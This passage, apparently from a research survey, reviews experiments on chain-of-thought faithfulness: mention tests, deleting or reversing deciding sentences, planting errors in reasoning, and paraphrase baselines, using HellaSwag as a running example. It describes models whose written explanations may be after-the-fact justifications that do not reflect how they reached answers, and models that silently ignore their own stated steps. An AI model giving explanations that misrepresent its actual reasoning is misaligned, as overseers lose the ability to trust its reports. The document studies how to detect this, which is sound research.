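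The phi-CCT still depends on how much a model writes, so Siegel and colleagues recommend asking for explanations of several lengths and plotting the two mention rates against each other. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for a model whose mentions carry no information and 1 for a perfect model. If the short and long explanations above came from the same model, the area would be 0.76. In their plots, pretrained and instruction-tuned models of the same size often lay at different points near the same curve, so tuning had mostly changed how much the models mentioned, whereas increasing model size shifted the curve.

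The method still has weaknesses. A program that searches for a word will count "the color is irrelevant" as a mention of color. If a question already contains a good enough reason for an answer, inserting a second reason may have no effect, even though the model would have used it if it had been the only one. The edits also cover only single adjectives and adverbs, so they don't test a change of verb like the pilot's.

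Siegel and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about the size trend. If there is one natural way to solve a problem, a capable model will probably solve it that way, and a model trained to write plausible explanations will describe it that way too. The explanation would then be accurate even if the model had no special ability to report on itself. This problem seems to apply to HellaSwag, because people find most of its answers obvious for much the same reasons. The researchers suggest testing models on tasks that can plausibly be solved in several ways, with edits that affect only some of those ways.

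### Removing or reversing the deciding sentence

Other experiments edit the question more heavily but don't check whether the explanation mentions the edit. In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about short stories, then removed the text that decided the answer and asked again. One story says that Cotton, a kitten who lives in a barn, "wasn't alone in her little home". XLNet, a model from 2019, correctly answered "no" to "Did she live alone?" and still answered "no" after that sentence was removed.

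After the deletion, six models of that generation still gave the original answer 44–58% of the time, down from 67–79%. OpenAI's later text-davinci-003 gave it 28% of the time. A careful reader would usually have answered "unknown".

These figures don't prove that the models ignored the deciding sentence when it was there, because a model can use the sentence when it has it and guess otherwise. The set-up also made guessing easier. Most questions required the model to pick a phrase from the story, so the researchers had to leave the answer in. For a question about where Alan goes after work, the edited story read "Alan works in an office. park."

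Their second edit is more convincing because the new story contradicts the old answer. For 275 yes-or-no questions, they rewrote by hand the part of the story that determined the answer, so that the answer was reversed. For "Was the house broken into?", the original story said that someone had apparently kicked in a door. In the new version, the door was open and the killers might have been invited in. The six models' accuracy fell from 78–94% to 59–73%, and text-davinci-003's fell from 94% to 62%.

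Only about 25 of the 275 rewrites just added or removed a word such as "not", and the models usually handled those. RoBERTa-large answered 73 questions correctly at first but failed to switch answers after the rewrite, and only six of those rewrites were of this kind. So a test that swaps single words, as the HellaSwag pilot does, could overstate how well a model reads.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also trained the six models to answer "unknown" when the deciding text was missing. This cut how often they gave the original answer after a deletion to 5–6%, but made no significant difference on the reversed stories, where the meaning had changed.

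These experiments show that a model can answer correctly without depending on the sentence that a person would cite as the reason. They are not evidence about whether models use the content of their explanations, because the models answered directly, with no explanation.

### The same answer with worse reasoning

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite pattern in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*. Their method, MATCHA, makes small changes to a question that are meant to disrupt the model's reasoning while preserving the question's meaning and the model's answer. It inserts random tokens, then replaces some of them with tokens that disrupt the reasoning most.

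In one example, Joan has nine balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two. After the method inserts stray text, including "amps-bal", a small version of DeepSeek-R1 still answers 16. But its reasoning counts "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with two balloons, reaches 18 and then mentions the mismatch.

The table shows the results for inserted tokens on StrategyQA, the commonsense dataset that includes the question about Poseidon. It covers questions that each model had answered correctly before the edit.

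| Model | Answer and reasoning right | Answer right, reasoning wrong | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% | 16.2% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 14.1% | 26.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 63.2% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.9% | 4.9% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 43.4% | 18.9% | 37.7% |

Jiang and colleagues take the middle column as support for the hypothesis that models often justify an answer after the fact instead of reasoning their way to it. Yet for every model, the edit made the answer wrong more often than it made only the reasoning wrong, so the answers weren't especially robust. The middle column also depends on GPT-3.5's judgment of the reasoning, which agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time, so a result of 4.9% could be largely noise.

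A more serious problem for testing content use is that the models had to answer before giving their reasoning, and text that a model hasn't yet written can't influence its answer. Jiang and colleagues chose this order on purpose because, when the reasoning comes first, damage to it often spreads to the answer, which they treat as a confounding factor. But this spread is the effect to look for when testing whether models use their explanations, and the design rules it out.

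MATCHA supports the narrower conclusion that a model can give a right answer and then fail to justify it. That is a good reason not to treat a correct answer as evidence of sound reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards as a record of how the model reached the answer. It doesn't show that a model that reasons before answering would ignore what it wrote.

### Mentioning a reason and relying on it

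The order of answer and explanation also shows the limits of mention tests. Llama 2 70B had a higher correlation on e-SNLI and ECQA when it answered before explaining, although its explanations could not have affected those answers. Atanasova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared four arrangements of predicting and explaining. The arrangement in which a single model predicted the answer and then explained it had the lowest rate of detected unfaithfulness on all three datasets, though the differences were modest.

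These results are a valid measure of whether explanations report the right factors, but a good score doesn't mean that the answer depended on the explanation. A person can decide on impulse and still accurately explain why a moment later. In the groceries example, the second imagined model might write "The man is leaving the house, so he will load the car." It would pass the mention test because its explanation reflects the word "exits", which did change its answer. But it would have chosen B even if the explanation had said something else.

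The first model could fail the same test while relying entirely on its explanation. After reading "exits", it might write "These groceries are for his mother, who lives across town" and choose B because of that sentence. The explanation doesn't mention that the man is leaving, so a mention test would count it as unfaithful. If the experimenter changed the sentence to "These groceries are for tonight's dinner at home", the model would switch to A.

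## Editing the explanation while the question stays the same

To tell the two models apart in the groceries example, the experimenter had to pair a context with an explanation written for a different context. Most experimenters make a smaller edit, altering one step of the explanation and checking whether the answer changes. Because the question stays the same, the edit can affect the answer only through the explanation.

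### Two ways to finish the test

The experimenter first collects an explanation and an answer from the model, splits the explanation into steps (usually sentences) and alters one of them. The model generated the later steps from the original version of that step, so they may still depend on it. Suppose the explanation about the dog and the bucket now begins "The dog is keen to have its bath, so it will stand still." This change achieves little if a later sentence still begins "Because the dog wants to escape". So the experimenter usually deletes everything after the altered step, then either asks for an answer at once or lets the model continue reasoning first.

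The two choices can give different results. A model that has to answer at once might pick ending D, where the woman gets into a bath tub with the dog, because it has just read that the dog is keen. If it can continue the explanation, the same model might write "But the dog is running around to avoid the bath" and return to C. Or the altered sentence might make D more likely but leave C slightly ahead, so that the model still picks C if it answers at once. If it continues, it might add that a keen dog will happily get into a tub, and then pick D.

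Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, prefer to let the model continue from the edited explanation. They argue that asking separately for the final answer lets the model work it out again from the question. Continuing is closer to how models normally reason, but the question is still in the model's input, and the additional text gives the model more opportunity to work the answer out again and recover from the edit.

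### An early test that included HellaSwag

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used both approaches in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks, and its explanations averaged four sentences. In the early-answering test, they cut each explanation off after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued the explanation from there before answering.

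For each test, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original explanation remained. Each score below is the area above that curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the explanation.

| Task | Early answering | Added mistake | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
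| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

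HellaSwag comes third on the mistake test, well behind algebra and logic but slightly ahead of the exam questions. It is also the only task on which explanations lowered accuracy, so they did influence the model's choice of ending. It is less clear how much of the 0.23 comes from the mistakes, because the model's sampling was partly random and rewriting the rest of an explanation would have changed some answers even without a mistake.

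The mistakes could be of any kind, and nobody recorded which answer each one supported. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After a mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the nearest choice in such cases, but here 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. The changed answer shows that the mistake had an effect, although 4.67% doesn't follow from it. Such a mismatch would be harder to spot on HellaSwag, where no arithmetic shows which ending an altered sentence supports.

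To study the effect of model size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of answers that differed with and without an explanation. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of those seven, including HellaSwag, it changed its answer more often than any other size tested. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from explanations. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and models of any given size changed theirs less often when the sums were easier. The researchers suggest that a model relies less on an explanation when it can already predict the answer confidently.

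If that is right, their HellaSwag result is out of date, because their model got only about 70% of the items right and later models do much better. But larger models may also keep their answers because they are better at repairing mistakes. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a grade-school math problem and asked them to finish it. A wrong equation reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, and the loss shrank sharply as models got larger. The answers alone don't show whether the larger models ignored the wrong equation or corrected it.

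A high flip rate can also have causes other than the model using its explanation. Yeo and colleagues ran the mistake test on three commonsense datasets with several ways of prompting Llama 2 70B. With Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own output, accuracy was weak and answers changed often. They attribute this to a general tendency to change its output.

### Three responses to an altered step

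A model can ignore an altered step, openly correct it or carry it through to the answer. Jia and Mu call these silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. The invented continuations below show how each might look after the sentence "The dog is keen to have its bath, so it will stand still."

| Response | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the step | "The woman has a bucket, so she can get some water on the dog. It will run off as soon as it can." | C |
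| Openly corrects it | "But the dog is running around to avoid the bath, so it isn't keen at all. It will run off." | C |
| Carries it through | "It will be happy to get into the water, and she can easily join it." | D |

A flip rate counts the first two responses as the same, but the second is good evidence that the model processed the altered step. The words "it isn't keen at all" make sense only as a reply to the claim that the dog is keen. If the experimenter had written that the dog was asleep, the correction would have been about sleep. The meaning of the edit affects the model's text but not its answer, because the model compared the step with the question and relied on the question.

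An open correction doesn't show that the original answer depended on the original reason. The correction puts that reason, that the dog wants to avoid the bath, back in the explanation, and the model may or may not use it to choose C. We can test this by asking for an answer before the model can write the correction. If it picks D first and C after correcting itself, its answer follows the explanation both times.

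*Project Ariadne* shows the problem with counting every unchanged answer as a failure. Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o-based agent and let the agent continue. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater". But the paper also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view, so in many of these cases it may have openly corrected the altered step. The evidence is also thin, because the set-up describes 500 queries but the results come from an audit of 30 reasoning traces.

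### When the model corrects a step without saying so

Silent correction is harder to interpret. The model rejects the altered step and continues from the original fact without comment, so its text can be identical to that of a model that ignored the step.

In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the altered step states that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model continues as if it were False, which is correct, and never mentions the discrepancy. Their main instructions to the AI judge that sorted the responses count this as self-correction, on the view that the model overrode the claim. Two human annotators counted it as ignoring the step, because nothing in the text engages with the claim. (The example has another weakness. The full expression is "not(True) and False", which is False whatever value the first part has, so the edit couldn't have changed the right answer.)

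This ambiguity affects a large share of the results. Jia and Mu had the judge sort 15,336 continuations that didn't carry the error through, and the share labeled as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the instructions. The human annotators were much more consistent, agreeing on 97% of 500 continuations, but they had a clear written rule that a response counts as a correction only if the text shows that the model detected the error. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rule, but not whether a model that wrote nothing about the error had processed it.

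Jia and Mu also looked for the difference inside the model by training small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activations. The best probe for detecting ignored steps was right 79% of the time, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common label. However, those labels came from the AI judge. On a small set labeled by a person, the probe was right 67% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing that the model had ignored the step.

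An experimenter might learn more by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to C and D after the altered sentence and after each later sentence. If D becomes more likely and then falls back, the edit probably influenced the model, which then recovered. If the probabilities never change, it is more likely that the edit had no influence.

### A definition that requires consistency

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) treat a silent correction as unfaithful. They inserted a block of flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. OpenAI's o3 wrote the blocks, each meant to lead to a particular wrong answer, and GPT-5 screened them. They tested twelve open reasoning models on the final 7,186 items, which cover seven tasks. Because each block has an intended wrong answer, it is closer to a valid semantic counterfactual than the unconstrained mistakes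 used in 2023.

They define faithfulness as

RF = 1[χ(o) = 1 and χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1]

where o is the original output and o′ is the output after the planted block. RF is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

- χ(o) = 1 if the original output is consistent. Each part must support the same conclusion as the part before it, or identify what was wrong with that part.
- χ(o′) = 1 if the new output is consistent in the same way, with the planted block as its first part.
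- κ(o, o′) = 1 if the planted block had an effect, meaning that the new reasoning or the new answer reaches a different conclusion from the original.

They apply the test only when the planted block and the model's original reasoning support different conclusions.

Suppose a model originally chose C in the dog's case and the planted block argues for D. If the model accepts the argument and answers D, it is faithful, though wrong. If it returns to C without comment, it fails the second condition. If it immediately points out the flaw and returns to C, it meets the second condition but fails the third, because its new reasoning and answer match the original ones. The formula therefore counts this open correction as unfaithful, even though the model clearly read the planted text. (The paper presents one self-correction as a faithful response, but the formula allows this only if the new reasoning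 or answer still differs from the original.)

By this definition, about half of all outputs were unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs for all models combined and for two large models.

| Task | All models | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 48% | 16% |
| Context understanding (biomedical questions) | 52% | 78% | 14% |
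| Table reasoning | 58% | 90% | 34% |
| Paper review | 58% | 91% | 71% |
| Logical reasoning | 58% | 89% | 9% |
| Legal decision | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Overall | 50% | 73% | 28% |

None of the tasks is about everyday events. Context understanding and legal decision are probably the closest, since both require a judgment about ordinary prose, though on specialist subjects. On average, models score much higher on both than on mathematics, but gpt-oss-120b does slightly worse on context understanding than on mathematics.

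Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a mathematical error before it can reach a conclusion, which encourages silent corrections, while a legal question has several defensible lines of argument. Their definition could also explain part of the gap between mathematics and law. A missing effect accounts for 54% of the failures in mathematics and 51% in code, but 19–25% in the other five tasks. If models can spot a flawed calculation more easily than a flawed legal argument, they will return to their original answer more often in mathematics, and the definition counts that as a failure even if they explain why. So the higher legal score may mean that models use legal reasoning more, or just that they are worse at finding flaws in it.

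The same doubt applies to a finding about reinforcement learning. Adding it after supervised training lowered the faithful share from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made answers depend more on the reasoning steps. But in 69% of the failures of the MiMo model with both kinds of training, the planted block had no effect. This could mean that the model had learned to ignore its reasoning, or that it had learned to catch errors.

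### How much the difficulty of the question matters

Jia and Mu tested whether a model relies more on its written steps when a question is hard for it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, drawn from GSM8K for arithmetic, MMLU for factual knowledge and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixed collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the explanation, removed everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, their main model, produced 21,238 continuations.

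The table shows how often each model carried the error through to a wrong answer. Its original accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% (87%) | 22% (75%) | 41% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% (55%) | 63% (41%) | 66% (40%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5% (39%) | 3% (52%) | 17% (20%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on the datasets that were harder for the model. The DeepSeek model carried fewer errors through and followed this pattern less closely, which Jia and Mu attribute mainly to self-checking learned in its reasoning training. It also scored far below its published GSM8K score of about 85%, so its results may not represent its normal behavior.

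The edits to GSM8K changed numbers and operators, while those to the other datasets changed text, so the type of edit could explain some of the differences. Jia and Mu therefore tried both types on GSM8K and on a harder arithmetic task from BBH. With numerical edits, Gemma carried the error through in 4% of cases on GSM8K and 65% on the BBH task. With text edits, the figures were 7% and 19%. Both rates were higher on the harder task, but the increase was much larger for numerical edits, which changed the calculation.

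The best evidence for factual questions comes from MMLU, where all the subjects share a four-choice format and the same kinds of edit. Gemma's final answer followed the error in 8% of cases in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and in 50% of cases in abstract algebra, where its accuracy was 38%. HellaSwag is probably closer to psychology, since recent models get most of its items right, so their answers should seldom follow an altered step.

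BBH includes some tasks that rely on everyday knowledge, but their results are less reliable because the scoring program sometimes misread answers that were words or option letters and counted right answers as wrong. The error rate was 16% for recognizing sarcasm, 34% for working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, 72% for judgments about causes and 85% for judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. When annotators checked 35 BBH continuations labeled as carrying the error through, they disagreed with 40% of the labels. In a small random sample, they put the rate for BBH at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the datasets stayed the same.

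The kind of text edit also made a large difference on MMLU. Confidently asserting a wrong answer led Gemma to a wrong answer 31% of the time, but negating a factual claim did so only 9% of the time. Negating a claim is much closer to changing "avoid" to "get" in the dog's explanation, while asserting a wrong answer gives Gemma an answer to copy. Jia and Mu's main result is that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains and the type of edit for 0.8%. But "type" in that model only distinguishes numerical edits from text edits, so the 0.8% does not include the difference between a confident wrong answer and a negated fact.

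A wrong answer after a text edit also doesn't prove that the model adopted the edited claim. To check, Jia and Mu measured the share of words unique to the altered step that reappeared in the continuation. On BBH, it was 1.7% when the model carried the error through and 0.8% when it ignored the step. The difference is in the expected direction, but both figures are tiny. However, a model could use an idea without repeating its words.

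### What swapping concepts adds

Operator swaps need an operator, and many steps in a commonsense explanation don't have one. "The woman has a bucket, so she can still get some water on it" has no plus sign and no obvious word to negate. A concept swap replaces a thing or idea in the step with another. For example, changing "bucket" to "towel" removes the reason to think that the woman can get the dog wet. Concept swaps can therefore test steps that operator swaps can't, but they don't determine which ending becomes right. If the woman has only a towel, C is less likely, but none of A, B or D is clearly supported.

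*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) splits an explanation into a beginning and an end, then has a model write a flawed alternative to the end. On CommonsenseQA, the flaws are concept swaps, operator errors, false generalizations, reordered logic and contradictions. A model then compares the two versions. The faithfulness score is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the original, averaged over the split points and kinds of error. *FACT-E* multiplies this by a second score, which estimates whether the explanation leads to the right answer.

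Sun and colleagues had models write several explanations for each question and used the combined score to pick the best one. They tested a full version of the method and a reduced version that checks fewer split points. On CommonsenseQA, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 83.8% with ordinary chain of thought, 84.9% with the full version, and 89.0% with the reduced version. The reduced version also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 61.6% with ordinary chain of thought to 72.7%.

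These gains suggest that the comparisons can help identify good explanations, but they don't show that the model used the explanations' content. Sun and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean sound connections between the steps. A model could prefer the bucket to the towel because the bucket matches the question, and still have chosen C because of the word "again". The accuracy results also combine all five kinds of error, so they don't isolate the effect of the concept swaps. A direct test would apply the same swaps to the explanation and measure how much the answer changes.

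### Whose reasoning is it?

In every experiment of this kind, the altered step is not the model's own reasoning, so the model's response to it may not show how it uses steps it wrote itself. Similarly, a person who finds an unfamiliar sentence in their notes may distrust it and still rely on the rest. Jia and Mu accept that their edits are unnatural, since no model spontaneously writes some of the sentences they plant.

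They reply that models increasingly receive reasoning they didn't write, such as results from software tools, text from retrieved documents and the work of other AI agents, so it is useful to know whether an error in that material will change a model's answer. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but whether a model uses its own explanations is a different question. A model that is easily misled by another agent's mistake might still ignore most of its own reasoning, or the reverse.

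Garcia's copying experiment is more direct evidence, because the small model copied a wrong answer line about as often after its own steps as after ready-made ones. But the model didn't write the added line in either condition, so the result doesn't show how the model would have responded to its own mistake.

Two changes to the method would reduce the problem. First, experimenters could take the alternative step from another explanation by the same model. If a model writes a hundred explanations for the dog question, it may write in a few of them that the dog will calm down once the woman holds it. Moving that sentence into another explanation introduces an error that the model sometimes makes unprompted, worded in the model's own style.

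Second, the altered step shouldn't contradict the question. "The dog is keen to have its bath" conflicts with a context that says the opposite, so a model has good reason to reject it whoever wrote it. Altering an inference that the context leaves open works better. "The dog will not stand still, so she will have to stay in the water with it" makes ending D more attractive without denying any stated fact, although it doesn't explain where the tub came from. If the model switches to D, the reason must have come from the explanation, because the context doesn't provide one.

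### Closed models

Editing a model's reasoning is straightforward when its developer has released the weights. The experimenter runs the model, puts the altered text in the section reserved for reasoning and lets the model continue from there. Closed models have to be used through the developer's interface. Han and colleagues report that these interfaces usually don't let users write the start of a model's response, and that many use checks such as digital signatures that make it harder to alter a reasoning trace.

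Han and colleagues therefore tried a substitute on the mathematics task with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025. They presented the flawed reasoning as the model's own earlier message and asked the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted as faithful on 87% of items and GPT-5.1 on 13%. GPT-5.1 often criticized the planted text as "the user's reasoning", so it was treating the text as someone else's work. For this reason, the researchers left both results out of their main comparison.

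The closed models in *Fragile Thoughts*, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also received their flawed steps as part of a task. The steps came from the dataset's reference solutions, and the models had to complete them. This tests whether a model can recover from an error in a solution it was given, but it leaves any private reasoning the model does unedited.

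## Comparisons needed before a changed or unchanged answer means anything

Suppose an experimenter reverses a reason in each of a model's explanations and 15% of the answers flip. The change in meaning may have caused these flips, or rewording the same sentences without changing their meaning might flip about as many. The 85% that stay the same are just as ambiguous, because the model may ignore its explanations in general or may not need them on easy questions. Both numbers need a comparison, and the HellaSwag pilot didn't report one for either.

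### The paraphrase baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, reworded 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. When they swapped the patient's gender, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions, or about 137. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%, or about 130. A difference of seven questions could easily be chance, so the 14.9% alone isn't clear evidence that the patient's gender affects the model's answers.

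An experimenter cannot change the meaning of a text without also changing its words. To change a patient's gender, for example, they could replace "male" with "female" once or change every pronoun, and each method changes grammar and word frequency differently. Causal inference researchers call this a compound treatment. Yang and colleagues liken the paraphrase to a placebo, which shows how much of a pill's effect comes from taking any pill.

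Replacing "avoid" with "get" in the explanation about the dog also changes several things at once. It reverses what the dog wants, replaces a less common word with a very common one, and produces a sentence that people seldom write about dogs. Either of the last two changes could affect the answer of a model that doesn't use what the dog wants.

The paraphrase baseline is how often answers change because of rewording alone. For a fair comparison, the paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under study. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 patient descriptions and asked whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. If an experimenter compares a one-word antonym swap with a completely rewritten paragraph, the baseline may be high enough to hide a real effect.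 If they compare a long edit with a single synonym swap, the baseline may be so low that the effect of rewording is mistaken for an effect of meaning.

Yang and colleagues calculate what share of the tokens the edit changes and have a model write a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, they use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target share.

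### Testing the difference

With both versions of each prompt, the experimenter can calculate

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where pᵢ is the original prompt for question i, pᵢ′ is the prompt with the edit under study, pᵢ″ is the matched paraphrase, and d measures how far the model's answer probabilities move. Suppose that reversing the dog's wishes lowers the probability of ending C from 95% to 60%, while a paraphrase lowers it to 90%. Using the total variation distance for d, Δ is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 .

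A paired t-test then checks whether the average Δ is above zero. Pairing helps because some questions are so finely balanced that almost any edit changes the answer. For d, Yang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a related symmetric measure that can't exceed 1. In their simulations, these measures were much better than flip rates at detecting moderate effects.

They applied the method to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. The dataset covers three yes-or-no decisions about each patient, such as whether to order tests. Its four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colorful language. Combining the three decisions and four edits with two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five showed a significant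 difference from matched paraphrases, all of them for colorful language on the smaller model.

Asking the same question repeatedly to measure random variation in the answers would not have been enough. The edit had a larger effect than this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

To check that the method wasn't too strict to detect an effect, Yang and colleagues also tried it where they expected one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline.

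A subtler effect also survived. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the odds of "professor" against "nurse" by about 40%, a highly significant result. Yet the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of this size to change its choice. Models are also confident on most HellaSwag items, so editing an explanation could have a real effect there that a COS would barely detect.

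A result below the baseline doesn't prove that an edit had no effect. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 descriptions, and, as Yang and colleagues point out, a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high.

Subtracting the baseline can also make a result look better. Akter and colleagues report a COS of 25.1% on HotpotQA for standard training without CSR, and an SIS of 78.2% for paraphrases, which means that rewording alone flipped 21.8% of the answers. If both figures describe the same model, changing the meaning flipped only about three points more answers than rewording did. With CSR, changing the meaning flipped 84.6% and rewording flipped 5.7%, a difference of 79 points. CSR's gain is therefore about 76 points after subtracting the baseline, compared with 59.5 before, though the two kinds of edit weren't matched for size. The same calculation isn't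 possible for HellaSwag because it has no SIS.

### Harmless edits differ too

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared several kinds of edit that should not change a question's right answer. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K, HotpotQA and MATH (a set of competition problems), and made up to five altered versions of each question. One version paraphrased the question, and another replaced two or three common words with synonyms. The other three changed only the presentation, by reordering the sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence.

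After matching the edits for size, Zhang and Guo found that paraphrases and synonyms changed the models' answers 19.69 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did. Paraphrases and synonyms changed more answers in 64 of the 68 combinations of model, dataset and prompting method tested. So an antonym compared with a baseline of layout changes could seem to have a 20-point effect even if a synonym would have had the same effect.

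The 20-point gap is less certain. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a 7-billion-parameter model checked them, while a simple program made the other edits and preserved every number. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the question, so a new answer could have been correct. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points. For an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, which Zhang and Guo had kept out of the main analysis, it was only about one point on the datasets where they expected a gap. A second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first on a sample of the decisions. The gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations. The abstract of an earlier version, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026), reports that the result lost statistical significance under stricter assumptions.

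A paraphrase is still the best baseline for an antonym swap, because both replace words that carry meaning, but someone has to check the paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models act first for a living being or an object, used a sensible procedure. One model rewrote 285 prompts under instructions that listed what to preserve, two other models independently compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers read 50 of the rewrites. The accepted paraphrases caused no statistically reliable change in any of the four models tested.

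The wording of the endings also affects accuracy on HellaSwag. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) paraphrased only the wrong endings, and the accuracy of the models they tested (1 to 8 billion parameters) fell by roughly 6 to 10%. Their scoring method keeps the most probable of several wordings for each ending, so an ordinary paraphrase would probably reduce accuracy less. Still, an experimenter who edits an explanation should leave the endings unchanged.

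### Questions that need no explanation

Interpreting an unchanged answer requires a different comparison, the question-only control, which measures the model's accuracy when it has the question, including the context and the endings, but no explanation. If a model does as well without explanations as with them, its answers may well stay the same however the explanations are damaged, so unchanged answers are little evidence of how the model treats explanations that it needs.

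Garcia makes this a requirement for interpreting an experiment that corrupts explanations:

accuracy with explanation − question-only accuracy > ε

Here ε is the smallest gap that the experimenter considers meaningful, and a statistical test also has to rule out a gap of zero. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-3B passes easily, scoring 97% with the explanation and 6% without it. On Garcia's 60 synthetic problems, Phi-3-mini passes with 80% and 23%, but Qwen 2.5-3B scores only 18% and 8%. That gap could be due to chance, so Garcia treats Qwen's results on those problems as descriptive only.

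In 2023, HellaSwag would have failed a check that explanations improve accuracy, because they lowered the accuracy of the model that Lanham and colleagues tested by five points. Later models leave little room for improvement. If a model gets 92% right without explanations, adding them can raise its accuracy by at most eight points.

Garcia's requirement is too strict for answers that change. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly without an explanation, but switches to the ending that an altered explanation supports. This is especially good evidence that the model uses the explanation's content, because it could have reached its original answer without the explanation. The control is mainly needed for answers that stay the same.

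An average gap of minus five points can also hide explanations that helped on many items and hurt on slightly more. Comparing each item separately is therefore better, because it shows where the explanation raises the probability of the right ending, say from 50% to 90%. Garcia did something similar for the synthetic problems, keeping only those where accuracy with the question alone was below 50% over three runs.

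*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same kind of control to test whether an explanation helps a reader. A second model predicts how the first will answer an altered question, once with the first model's explanation and once with only its original answer. The explanation counts as actively helpful only if the prediction is right with it and wrong without it.

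### Endings that need no context

Models can answer many HellaSwag items without the context. Zellers and colleagues used adversarial filtering to prevent this, but it removes only the clues that classifiers available at the time can detect.

In *What the HellaSwag?*, a predecessor of *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) checked how much of this problem remains. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for flaws in all 10,042 items of HellaSwag's validation set, which most people use for testing.

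| Flaw | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
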